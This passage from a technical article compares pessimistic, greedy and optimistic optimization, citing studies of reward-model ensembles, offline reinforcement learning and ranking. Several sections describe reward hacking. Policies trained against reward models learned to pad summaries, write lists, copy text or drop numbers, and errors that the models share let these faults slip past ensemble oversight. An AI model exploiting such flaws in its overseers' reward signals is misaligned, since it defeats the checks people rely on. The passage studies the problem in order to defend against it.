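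For the main tests, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that applies the rule to one word piece at a time. PEPO's win rate rose during training and then stayed level. At its peak, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1 percent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Two other pessimistic versions of DPO reached 70.7 and 69.7 percent with Llama, and 82.8 and 72.4 percent with Mistral. Both of those methods assume that the developer knows the policy that produced the answers in the data, or one close to it. That assumption failed in these tests because the data came from a mixture of models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues found a smaller gap in a synthetic test where the assumption held.

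They prove an upper bound on PEPO's regret that, like the earlier results on pessimism, requires only single-policy coverage. The proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers, and it needs a much larger ensemble than the two or three versions they trained. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible answers each and a 10 percent chance that the bound fails, their formula requires 65 versions. With the Zephyr and Mistral models, more versions made the results worse because each had less data to learn from. Coste and colleagues avoided this by giving every reward model all the comparisons, but their reward models then had more in common.

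PEPO also produces a sampling rule over several versions of a model instead of one trained network. A developer can use PEPO as the last step of training but can't simply continue training from that rule.

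## Which errors can an ensemble's disagreement not reveal?

An ensemble's disagreement can reveal an error only if some members don't make it. If all of them overrate an answer by a similar amount, the penalty for uncertainty stays small, and a pessimistic optimizer accepts the answer as readily as one that maximizes the estimate. The protection an ensemble gives therefore depends on how much of the error its members share.

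### Shared and private error

The score that member j gives an answer has three parts:

score = q + c + u_j

Here q is the answer's true quality, c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u_j is member j's private error. The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested all pass c on in full:

- mean = q + c + average private error
- minimum = q + c + lowest private error
- mean − λ × variance = q + c + average private error − λ × variance of the private errors

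Adding the same error c to every score doesn't change how far apart the scores are, so the variance can't reveal c. The exact formula from Hahami and colleagues has the same problem, as does any rule whose result rises by 1 when every score rises by 1.

In this made-up example with five members, every member overrates the padded answer by 1.5 points, apart from its private error:

| Answer | True quality | Shared error | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
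|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Padded | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.49 |

All three rules pick the padded answer. The members disagree less about it than about the short answer, so a larger λ only increases its lead.

### The effective number of members

Suppose each member's total error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. In the split above, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from c. Averaging J members divides the private part by J and leaves the shared part alone:

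variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent members:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, five members count as 1.7, and no number of members counts as more than 2.

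Disagreement can even fall while the ensemble's error rises. The average variance among the members' scores plus the variance of the mean's error always equals σ², the variance of each member's error. If the correlation between the errors of five members with σ = 1 rises from 0 to 0.9, their disagreement drops from 0.8 to 0.08, while the error variance of their mean rises from 0.2 to 0.92. A penalty proportional to disagreement would therefore shrink by 90 percent when it should grow.

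### Why the scores alone are not enough

A cleverer calculation on the scores can't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August, prove that the members' scores cannot identify the shared error. Take any function h that gives each answer a number and averages zero over the possible answers to a prompt. Now add h to the true quality of every answer and subtract it from the shared error. The sum q + c is unchanged, so every score is unchanged, and so is anything a developer could compute from the scores. (The proof requires h to average zero because an equal error on every answer to a prompt wouldn't affect which answer wins.)

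The five scores would be the same if the padded answer in the example were really worth 2.5 and the models shared no error. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

An outside check has its own errors, which are easy to mistake for an error the members share. If the check rates an answer half a point too low, every member appears to overrate that answer by half a point. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, but measuring it against one noisy check gave 1.63. Using two checks with unrelated errors gave 0.62. This method multiplies the error measured against one check by the error measured against the other and averages the products, so the noise cancels.

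### What a search does with the shared error

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much a best-of-K search can overstate its winner. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the average overstatement is at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's mean error. This is the √(2 ln N) from the optimizer's curse, multiplied by the size of the error that averaging leaves behind. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one member, 2.04 for five and 1.86 for infinitely many. With 1,024 candidates, the limit for five members is 2.88, so a larger search can more than use up what the extra four members gained. An opponent who deliberately looks for confident errors may do worse damage than this bound allows for.

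Their test with real models used reward models from three families to pick among answers written by two small language models, SmolLM2 and Qwen-0.5B. A reward model from a fourth family stood in for true quality. The table shows the results for the best of 32 answers, in standardized score units:

| Answers written by | Reward models | Effective number | Overstatement of the winner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
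| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They cut the overstatement by a third in one case and almost half in the other, but regret fell by only 10 and 16 percent, respectively. The effective number may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because noise in the stand-in for quality looks like error the models share. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having more models from the effect of which models were used.

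A second test avoided both problems by using math problems with checkable answers and trying every combination of five reward models. On 120 test problems, the mean of all five picked a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and the uncertainty-penalized mean 13 times each, and the best single model 9 times. No rule was reliably better than the plain mean, but the test could have missed a modest advantage because SmolLM2 got only 3 percent of its answers right and 59 percent of the problems had no correct answer to pick.

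### Errors that every reward model learned

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether members with less in common make a better ensemble. Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences to make reward models, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

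All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons, but they often disagreed under optimization. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. The answer that one model scored highest also got higher scores from models from the same pretraining run than from models from other runs, which suggests that models from the same run shared some mistakes.

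On a task of summarizing online posts, best-of-N with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time using a single model, 87.3 percent using the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90 percent using the mean of a pretraining ensemble. More pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean with small reward models, but overall the mean was the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives. These results are less encouraging for pessimism than those of Coste and colleagues, whose labels came from a gold model instead of people.

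Even the pretraining ensembles had failures that all five members shared:

- A reward model for helpful dialogue led the policy to write lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were in list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning, the share was around 50 percent for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- A reward model for summary quality led to summaries twice as long, with about twice as much text copied from the post.
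- A reward model for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries that left out numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Summary length is one example. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so every member learned that longer is better. The policy then wrote summaries much longer than any in the data. With no examples of that length to correct them, all the members kept scoring longer summaries higher. The critics for the simulated hopper robot agreed about unrecorded actions for much the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

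The evaluation also had a shared error. Measured exploitation was lower when the evaluator was a large reward model trained on the same preferences than when it was a separate language model that had not been trained on them.

An ensemble's disagreement is a weak guide to its error even before any optimization. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained a reward model on all of their human comparisons and treated it as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from that model, so that they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and highest, at 0.36, with 42. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to train on also worked no better than choosing at random.

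Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggest that thousands of members might be enough, but more members would not expose an error that all of them share. Their experiments covered only summarization. *RewardUQ* (2026), a broader comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, reports that model size and initialization made the most difference.

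### Do different model families make different mistakes?

An ensemble built from different companies' models may still have many errors that disagreement doesn't reveal, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

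Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When models graded others, they favored models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model's 67 percent, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

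Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, which is what a reward model does, they were equivalent to 1.99. The correlation was hardly higher for pairs from the same family (about 0.44) than for pairs from different families (0.39), and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

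Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous questions, where the majority view is a doubtful standard. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

The effective number can also make an ensemble look safer than it is, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of members. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every model is wrong at once. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent, while a bell-curve model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen failures is a small number, but taking the minimum depends on at least one member getting the answer right, and on these problems none did.

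These studies measured models that answer questions or judge answers, before anyone optimized against them. Optimization could make shared errors more common, since it searches for answers on which the members are wrong together.

### What would add independence

Ensemble members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are barely independent, while members from different pretraining runs are more so. Training each member on a different sample of the same comparisons made no significant difference in Gleave and Irving's tests. Such samples still contain the labelers' errors. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a model trained on 60,000 human comparisons learned to summarize articles by copying their first sentences. Its developers thought labelers under time pressure had preferred copied text because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. Any reward model trained on those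 labels could learn the same preference, whatever its architecture. Labels collected from other people, or under other conditions, would be less likely to reflect it.

A verifier, such as a program that checks a math answer or runs tests on code, measures quality without relying on anyone's preferences, but it works only where answers can be checked. Elsewhere, a developer may have to use another learned model. Afrin and Shihab found that two such models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality for the open-ended ones.

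People are more independent of each other than models are, though not fully. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, assuming the annotators are interchangeable. The main obstacle to using them is cost. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee on the winner's overstatement that uses two outside checks, and tried it with 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for the small sample was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that an informative guarantee would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

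Finding a shared error can take much less work than showing that there is none. Eisenstein and colleagues identified the lists, the padding and the missing numbers by hand, then confirmed them by comparing simple statistics, such as length and the share of answers with lists, between the policy's outputs and the preference data. A large shift in such a statistic doesn't prove that quality fell, but it gives a human reader something to check.

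## What does pessimism cost, and when does a greedy or optimistic choice do better?

A penalty for uncertainty does harm whenever the uncertain option is the better one. Suppose an analyst can take a known option worth exactly 1, or an untested option with a single reading whose error is 1. The lower-bound rule takes the untested option only if the reading is above 1 + λ. Passing that option over costs 2 if it is truly worth 3, and taking it costs 1 if it is truly worth 0. The expected regret is:

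| Penalty strength | Untested option worth 3 | Untested option worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| λ = 2 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| λ = 4.29 | 1.98 | almost 0 |

With the penalty of 4.29 that protected the analyst in a search over 10,000 options, the analyst here loses almost the whole gain of 2. If the analyst thinks the untested option is worth 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, expected regret is lower with λ = 0 than with λ = 2 when p is above about 14 percent.

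Dropping the penalty doesn't help in a wide search, though. Suppose one of 10,000 untested options is worth 3 and the others are worth 0. Greedy selection finds the good one about one time in five and otherwise picks a worthless one, so it averages about 0.6. With λ = 4.29, the analyst nearly always takes the known option and averages 1.02. Doing much better would take more readings.

### No rule wins on every problem

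*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares pessimism, greedy selection and optimism when the learner chooses an option once, using a fixed set of readings. The rules rank each option by its average reading plus α/√n, where n is its number of readings. A rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if α is zero and optimistic if α is positive.

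A rule's worst-case regret is the largest expected regret it can have across all possible true values of the options. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a substantially smaller worst-case regret. Every rule in the family is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, as long as its adjustment is no wider than a standard confidence margin.

Suppose one option is known to be worth exactly 0.5, and the other is estimated from 100 readings with a standard error of 0.1. A pessimist who subtracts two standard errors (λ = 2) does worst when the second option is about 0.165 better than the first. The pessimist then misses it 64 percent of the time, for an expected regret of 0.105. An optimist who adds two standard errors has the same worst-case regret, when the second option is 0.165 worse. The greedy chooser's worst-case regret is only 0.017, at a gap of 0.075 in either direction. Four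 times as many readings would halve all three worst-case regrets. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, so it does not reflect the sixfold difference between the greedy chooser and the other two.

The rules differ more in how they perform on particular problems. As shown earlier, the pessimist's regret is at most twice the best option's margin. The optimist's regret is at most twice the margin of the option it chooses. This is because the chosen option's upper bound is at least as high as the best option's upper bound, which is at least the best option's true value, and the chosen option's true value is at most two margins below its own upper bound. The optimist therefore does well when the data measure every bad option precisely, even if they barely cover the good ones. Xiao and colleagues' bound for greedy selection is small only when a good option and all the options worse than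 it have many readings, and in that case the pessimist and the optimist also do well.

They tested this on simulated problems with 100 options, whose true values were spaced 0.01 apart and went up to 1. In two of the tests, one good option (the best or the tenth best) received 30 percent of the readings, and the other 99 shared the rest equally. Pessimism had the lowest regret in both. In a third test, the best option received only 1 in 10,000 readings, and in a fourth, the ten best options received only a tiny share. Optimism did best in both of those.

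With only two options, pessimism did best on the half of the problems where the option with more readings was the better one, and optimism did best on the other half. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of options and gave many readings to a random half or quarter of them, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100 percent.

A random half of a long list almost always includes some good options. With 100 options, the chance that none of the best five is in that half is about 3 percent. Xiao and colleagues also compare their regret bounds for the pessimist and the optimist when a random 5 of 10 options are well measured. They prove that the pessimist's bound is lower for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of well-measured options. The possible exception is the set of the five worst options.

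This favors pessimism only if the record resembles a random sample or a sensible person's choices, and some records are worse than either. For example, a shop that has just added new products has thousands of readings for its old products and none for the new ones. If most of the new products are better, optimism wins.

Xiao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to claims by Buckman, Jin and their coauthors that pessimism is optimal. The findings conflict less with the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues than they might seem to. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) explains that Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the coverage number C\* before looking for the worst case, which limits how rarely the best option can appear in the data. Xiao and colleagues allow the best option to be the one with the fewest readings.

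### Two ways to score a rule across problems

A stricter standard compares a rule on each problem with whichever minimax optimal rule does best on that problem. Some online learning algorithms, which keep collecting data as they learn, meet a standard of this kind. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet this standard when the data are fixed.

The proof uses two problems that differ only in which option is better. Suppose two options have 100 readings each and differ by 0.3, but the learner doesn't know which is better. Greedy selection picks the wrong one 1.7 percent of the time. A rule that adds 0.2 to option 1's estimate is wrong only 0.02 percent of the time if option 1 is better, but 24 percent of the time if option 2 is. No rule can do as well as this one when option 1 is better and also do as well as the rule that adds 0.2 to option 2's estimate when option 2 is better.

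More data makes greedy selection look worse in this comparison. With 400 readings each and a head start of 0.1, greedy selection is wrong about once in 90,000 tries and the favored rule about once in 130 million, so the ratio of their error rates rises from about 80 to about 1,400. This standard is harsh, since few people would worry about an error rate of 1 in 90,000 just because a lucky bias would have lowered it.

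Xiao and colleagues therefore propose dividing a rule's regret by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, assuming someone has told the learner which option is best. In the opening example, let the known option have 10,000 readings, so that its standard error is 0.01. The untested option still has a standard error of 1. Using these as the measure of difficulty, the results are roughly:

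| | Untested option worth 3 | Untested option worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1 | 0.01 |
| Greedy regret ÷ difficulty | 0.05 | 16 |
| Pessimist's regret ÷ difficulty (λ = 2) | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The greedy chooser's worst score is 16 and the pessimist's is 1.0. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimist's score is at most about √(log n), where n is the total number of readings, while the greedy and optimistic rules' scores can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

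This justifies pessimism for someone who accepts the weighting. The weighting counts a large regret less when the best option has few readings, which is when pessimism does badly. An analyst who missed an option worth 3 might still care about the loss, even if the option's value was hard to estimate.

### Adjusting a setting instead of picking from a list

The examples so far have separate options with separate errors, but many optimizers adjust a continuous setting, where small mistakes reduce the benefit only slightly. Suppose a clinic chooses a dose x with a benefit of 2θx − x², which is highest at x = θ. It estimates θ with a standard error of 0.1. If it gives the estimated best dose, its average regret is 0.01, the square of the standard error.

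The uncertainty in the benefit of dose x is 2 × 0.1 × x, so a lower bound penalizes large doses more. The dose that maximizes this bound is 0.1λ below the estimated best dose. With λ = 2, its average regret is 0.05, five times that of the greedy choice, provided the true best dose is well above zero. Quadrupling the data divides both regrets by four, so the ratio stays the same.

Pessimism does better if the best dose is close to zero. If θ = 0 and doses cannot be negative, the average regret is 0.005 for the greedy clinic and less than 0.0001 for the pessimistic one. The penalty helps when the familiar choice is nearly right, but otherwise it moves the dose away from the best estimate for no benefit.

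### Averaging over a prior

A chooser with a prior minimizes average regret by picking the option with the highest posterior mean, because the best option's average value is the same whatever they choose. This is greedy selection on estimates adjusted for the prior, with no penalty for uncertainty.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* extends this to rules that learn from logged data, averaging regret over both the true values and the data that could have been recorded. If the prior is correct, greedy selection has average regret no higher than that of any other rule, including any pessimistic one. The thesis also proves an upper bound on greedy selection's average regret that scales like the bound Jin and colleagues found for pessimism. The bound depends on how uncertain the learner is about the best action, even though greedy selection contains no penalty.

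The thesis also reduces the uncertainty about untested actions by assuming that related actions share a hidden factor. Suppose each action's value is the sum of a shared part with a variance of 3 and an individual part with a variance of 1, the proportions in the thesis's simulations. Before any data, an action's value has a standard deviation of 2. Enough readings of the other actions reveal the shared part, which lowers the standard deviation to 1 even if the action itself is never tested. A lower-bound rule that treats each action separately would still penalize the untested action as if its standard deviation were 2.

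The result depends on the prior. As shown earlier, an analyst whose prior overrates untested options can pick a worthless one most of the time. Choosing by a lower bound on the raw estimates avoids that mistake.

### Regret that is rarely exceeded

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh argue in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2024) that pessimism also fails under a more cautious aim. They look for the choice with the smallest upper bound on regret that holds with high probability, such as 90 percent. They call choosing by lower bounds "inherently flawed" for this purpose.

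In a numerical version of their example, one option is worth exactly 0, and ten others have independent posteriors, each with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A pessimist with λ slightly above 2 gives the ten options lower bounds just below 0 and so takes the certain one. The best of the ten is worth 3.54 on average, so that is the pessimist's average regret. A greedy chooser takes any of the ten and has an average regret of 1.54. The 90th percentile of regret is 4.3 for the pessimist and 3.0 for the greedy chooser.

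An uncertain option may turn out to be very good or very bad, but the penalty accounts only for the bad possibilities. Regret includes the loss from missing a good option, so avoiding uncertain options exposes the pessimist to high regret.

Petrik and colleagues propose an algorithm, BRMOB, that directly minimizes upper bounds on this kind of regret and can choose at random among several options. Suppose two options have the same posterior mean and independent uncertainties of 1. Always choosing one of them keeps regret below 1.81 with 90 percent probability, while choosing each half the time keeps it below 1.16. The average regret is 0.56 either way. These figures refer to the policy's average result over many uses. A patient who tosses a coin once still ends up with one option, so randomizing is more useful to a website with many visitors than to a patient.

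In their simulations, BRMOB generally did best, and greedy selection clearly beat FlatOPO, an existing method based on lower bounds. FlatOPO's penalty grows with the number of unknown weights that determine the options' values. At the 90 percent level, it subtracts 7.6 standard deviations with 5 weights and 24 with 50, far more than any λ discussed so far. Petrik and colleagues report trying other penalty strengths and finding none that beat greedy selection. Their simulations gave every method the correct prior, which removes the main reason to distrust the greedy choice.

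### When the learner can keep trying

All of these rules make one choice from old data. Many learners start with old data but keep collecting more, and for them the best rule depends on how many rounds remain.

Suppose the known option gives a reward of 1 per round. The untested option gives either 3 or 0 per round, and trying it once reveals which. With T rounds left, trying it first and then keeping the better option gives a higher total reward on average if the chance that it gives 3 is above 1/(2T + 1). This threshold is 33 percent with one round left, 4.8 percent with 10, and about 0.5 percent with 100.

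Sentenac and colleagues study this transition for learners that begin with logged data and then choose among the same options for T rounds. They measure regret against the best option and, separately, against the policy that produced the data. The second measure matters to a company that would be replacing its current policy.

If the data cover every option except one, the optimistic algorithm does badly early on because it tries the unexplored option first, even when there is only one round and the data already contain good options. The pessimistic algorithm does badly later if the good options have few readings, because it doesn't explore enough to find them. Neither is better for every number of rounds T and every kind of data, so we can't pick one in advance if we don't know how many rounds there will be.

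Their own algorithm shifts from pessimism toward optimism over the rounds. They prove that, at any point, it performs nearly as well as the better of the two. The analysis covers only a short list of options whose values stay fixed, though they expect the idea to apply more widely.

Old data also reduce an optimistic learner's regret. Sentenac and colleagues describe earlier work on an optimistic learner whose total regret normally grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the learner starts with an amount of data that also grows logarithmically, its total regret stays below a constant. The data have to be spread over the options, because more readings of the usual choice give no information about the others.

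### Errors that cannot be undone

The usual reply to the Bayesian argument is that maximizing the average is the wrong aim when a single mistake is irreversible. If an untested option is worth 3 with a probability of 90 percent and −10 otherwise, its average is 1.7, so a Bayesian takes it over a known option worth 1. Someone who faces a hundred unrelated choices like this will probably end up with about 170, and has only a 4 percent chance of getting less than the 100 that the known options would give. But if the choice comes only once and a loss of 10 is irreversible, there are no later gains to offset that loss.

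A Bayesian can reasonably reply that if the loss ends everything, −10 understates it, because it leaves out all the later choices that the loss prevents. At any value below −17, the option's average is lower than 1 and a greedy chooser rejects it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to change the values before changing the rule. The disagreement is about whether the chooser can credibly estimate the loss and its probability. When both are guesses, a rule based on how bad an option could plausibly be may be easier to apply than one that needs an exact average.

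According to Petrik and colleagues, a lower bound is the right rule when the chooser wants the highest floor that an option's value will exceed with a given probability, rather than to limit regret. If the posterior is normal and the chooser must pick a single option, the best one has the highest lower bound, with λ set to 1.28 for 90 percent confidence or 2.33 for 99 percent. As with the Bayesian adjustment described earlier, λ doesn't depend on the number of options.

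Under this aim, their own example no longer counts against pessimism, because a missed opportunity raises regret but doesn't lower the floor. At 90 percent confidence, each uncertain option has a floor of 0.72, so the chooser takes one of them. At 99 percent, the floor is −0.33, so the chooser takes the certain option worth 0.

Xiao and colleagues mention another justification, from decision theory. A person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, ranks options by their worst case over a set of possible probabilities. This shows that pessimism can be consistent, but it isn't a reason to adopt the axioms.

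A lower bound on an option's average value also gives less protection against irreversible harm than it may seem. Suppose 10,000 readings show that an option is worth 1.2 on average, including a 1 percent chance of losing 50. With so many readings, the standard error is only about 0.05, so the lower bound at λ = 2 is about 1.1. The pessimist takes this option over a known one worth 1, and accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster each time. The penalty reflects only uncertainty about the average. To protect against a rare disaster that already appears in the data, the chooser has to limit how bad any single outcome can be, or assign the disaster a much larger loss.

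## Do pessimistic optimizers prefer whatever is already familiar?

Pessimistic optimizers do prefer familiar options, because the penalty for uncertainty shrinks as readings accumulate, and the options that people or systems have already been choosing get more readings. If two options have the same estimate, a lower-bound rule picks the one with more readings. A newer option wins only if its estimate is higher by more than the difference between the two penalties.

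Suppose single readings scatter by 1 and λ = 2, so the penalty is 2/√n. An established option with 10,000 readings has a penalty of 0.02, and a new option faces this handicap:

| Readings of the new option | Its penalty | Lead it needs over the established option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The handicap depends only on the number of readings, so it is the same for a good new option and a bad one. Whether the handicap helps depends on why the familiar options became familiar.

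### Good behavior from the wrong rewards

A preference for the familiar can produce good behavior even when the rewards carry no information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took public records of simulated robots and replaced every reward with zero in one version, a random number between 0 and 1 in another, and its negative in a third. They then ran five offline algorithms on the altered records: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; CQL; IQL, which has no explicit pessimism; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target score.

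The table shows ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL data. The mixed data come from many different policies.

| Data | Recorded behavior | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
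| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper's medium dataset, training on any of the three wrong rewards worked better than training on the true one. The true reward favors staying upright and moving forward, so the negated version penalizes both. The robot trained on the negated reward still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the dataset.

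Li and colleagues explain this by two things acting together. One is pessimism, which gives the learner what they call a survival instinct, an incentive to stay in situations that the data cover over the long run, not just at the next step. Suppose every reward is zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learner's estimates for situations outside the data fall to −200, the lowest value that the settings for ATAC and PSPI allow here. A policy that always stays within the data then has an estimated value of 0, while one that leaves after 10 steps has an estimated value of −200 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −181.

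If each recorded step instead has a reward of −1, as it might if the reward were negated, staying forever is worth −100 and leaving after 10 steps is worth about −190, so the learner still stays. This preference depends on severe pessimism. If the floor were −100 instead of −200, the two policies would be worth the same.

The other half of the explanation is the data. A hopper run ends when the robot falls, and in the medium data a run's score is almost proportional to its length. To stay within the recorded data, a learner therefore has to keep the robot upright. Imitation lacks this incentive, because it copies a recorded action even if the run ended right after it.

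Every halfcheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot moves, so staying within the recorded data doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. With the wrong rewards, ATAC scored below the recorded average on the halfcheetah data that combine medium and expert runs. The mixed hopper data also allow many ways of staying upright, some of them poor. The wrong rewards did little harm on expert data, because nearly all the recorded behavior is good.

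A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the recorded reward among policies that stay within the data. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, among others. If all of these policies are good, the reward hardly matters. More varied data can therefore lead to a worse policy when the reward is wrong, even though it improves the best policy that a learner could find with the right reward.

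Two choices in the experiments helped the learner. The researchers deleted the steps in which hopper and walker2d fell, because otherwise falling would have been familiar too. They also set the strength of pessimism for each data set and each reward by measuring true scores in the simulator, which a developer with only the wrong reward couldn't do. The deletion alone doesn't explain hopper's result, since ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the same deletion. But the effect was much weaker for some algorithms. CQL scored 81.4 on walker2d's medium data with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

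They also tested 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. At inserting a peg, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 83 to 92 percent with the wrong ones. At opening a drawer, imitation succeeded 88 percent of the time, and ATAC did worse with every reward. The researchers had marked success as a state that lasts forever, while failed runs timed out. They say that without that mark, the data generally wouldn't favor good behavior, because every run would have the same length.

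A score near 100 on hopper's medium data is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm learned from rewards. The mixed hopper data are a better test, since the true reward was worth 24 to 53 points to ATAC there. Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well, as a control. They also propose a measure of how much a data set helps:

best possible score ÷ (best possible score − lowest score with a wrong reward)

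On a scale where 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 11.8 for hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the halfcheetah data with medium and expert runs. The same control is useful for language models, where picking the most typical answer without a reward produced most of the gain from caution on grade-school math.

### Search results and recommendations

Ranking systems learn from logged clicks on items that an earlier system chose to show. Cief and colleagues derive an upper limit on the pessimistic optimizer's error in this setting. As in the earlier proofs, the limit depends only on how well the log covers the best choice, here the best list of items. With 100 items and lists of four, the limit is about a fifth as large when the log comes from a nearly optimal system as when it comes from random lists.

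One of their bounds subtracts √(log(1/δ)/2n) from an item's click rate, where n is the number of times users saw it and δ is the accepted chance of error. At δ = 0.05, an item with a 50 percent click rate over 1,000 showings has a lower bound of 0.46. A new item would need six clicks in its first six showings to beat that. If its click rate were 60 percent, it would need 78 showings, and ranking by lower bounds does nothing to ensure it gets them.

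To test the method, Cief and colleagues fitted models of user behavior to search logs from Yandex and used them to simulate clicks, so they knew the best list for each query. On the ten most frequent queries, lower bounds beat greedy estimates at almost every setting of δ. The researchers also chose δ using the first five days of data and applied it to the remaining 23. Pessimism helped most with about 100,000 logged lists per query. It helped less with small logs, because everything was uncertain, and with very large ones, because there was little uncertainty to correct. In a test where the learner assumed the wrong model of user behavior, the Bayesian lower bounds still had half the error of the greedy estimates.

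Overlooking a good item counts as an error in these tests, so pessimism gained more than it lost on these logs. The tests don't give separate results for new or rarely shown items, and the learner chooses only once, from a fixed log.

### The same choice, round after round

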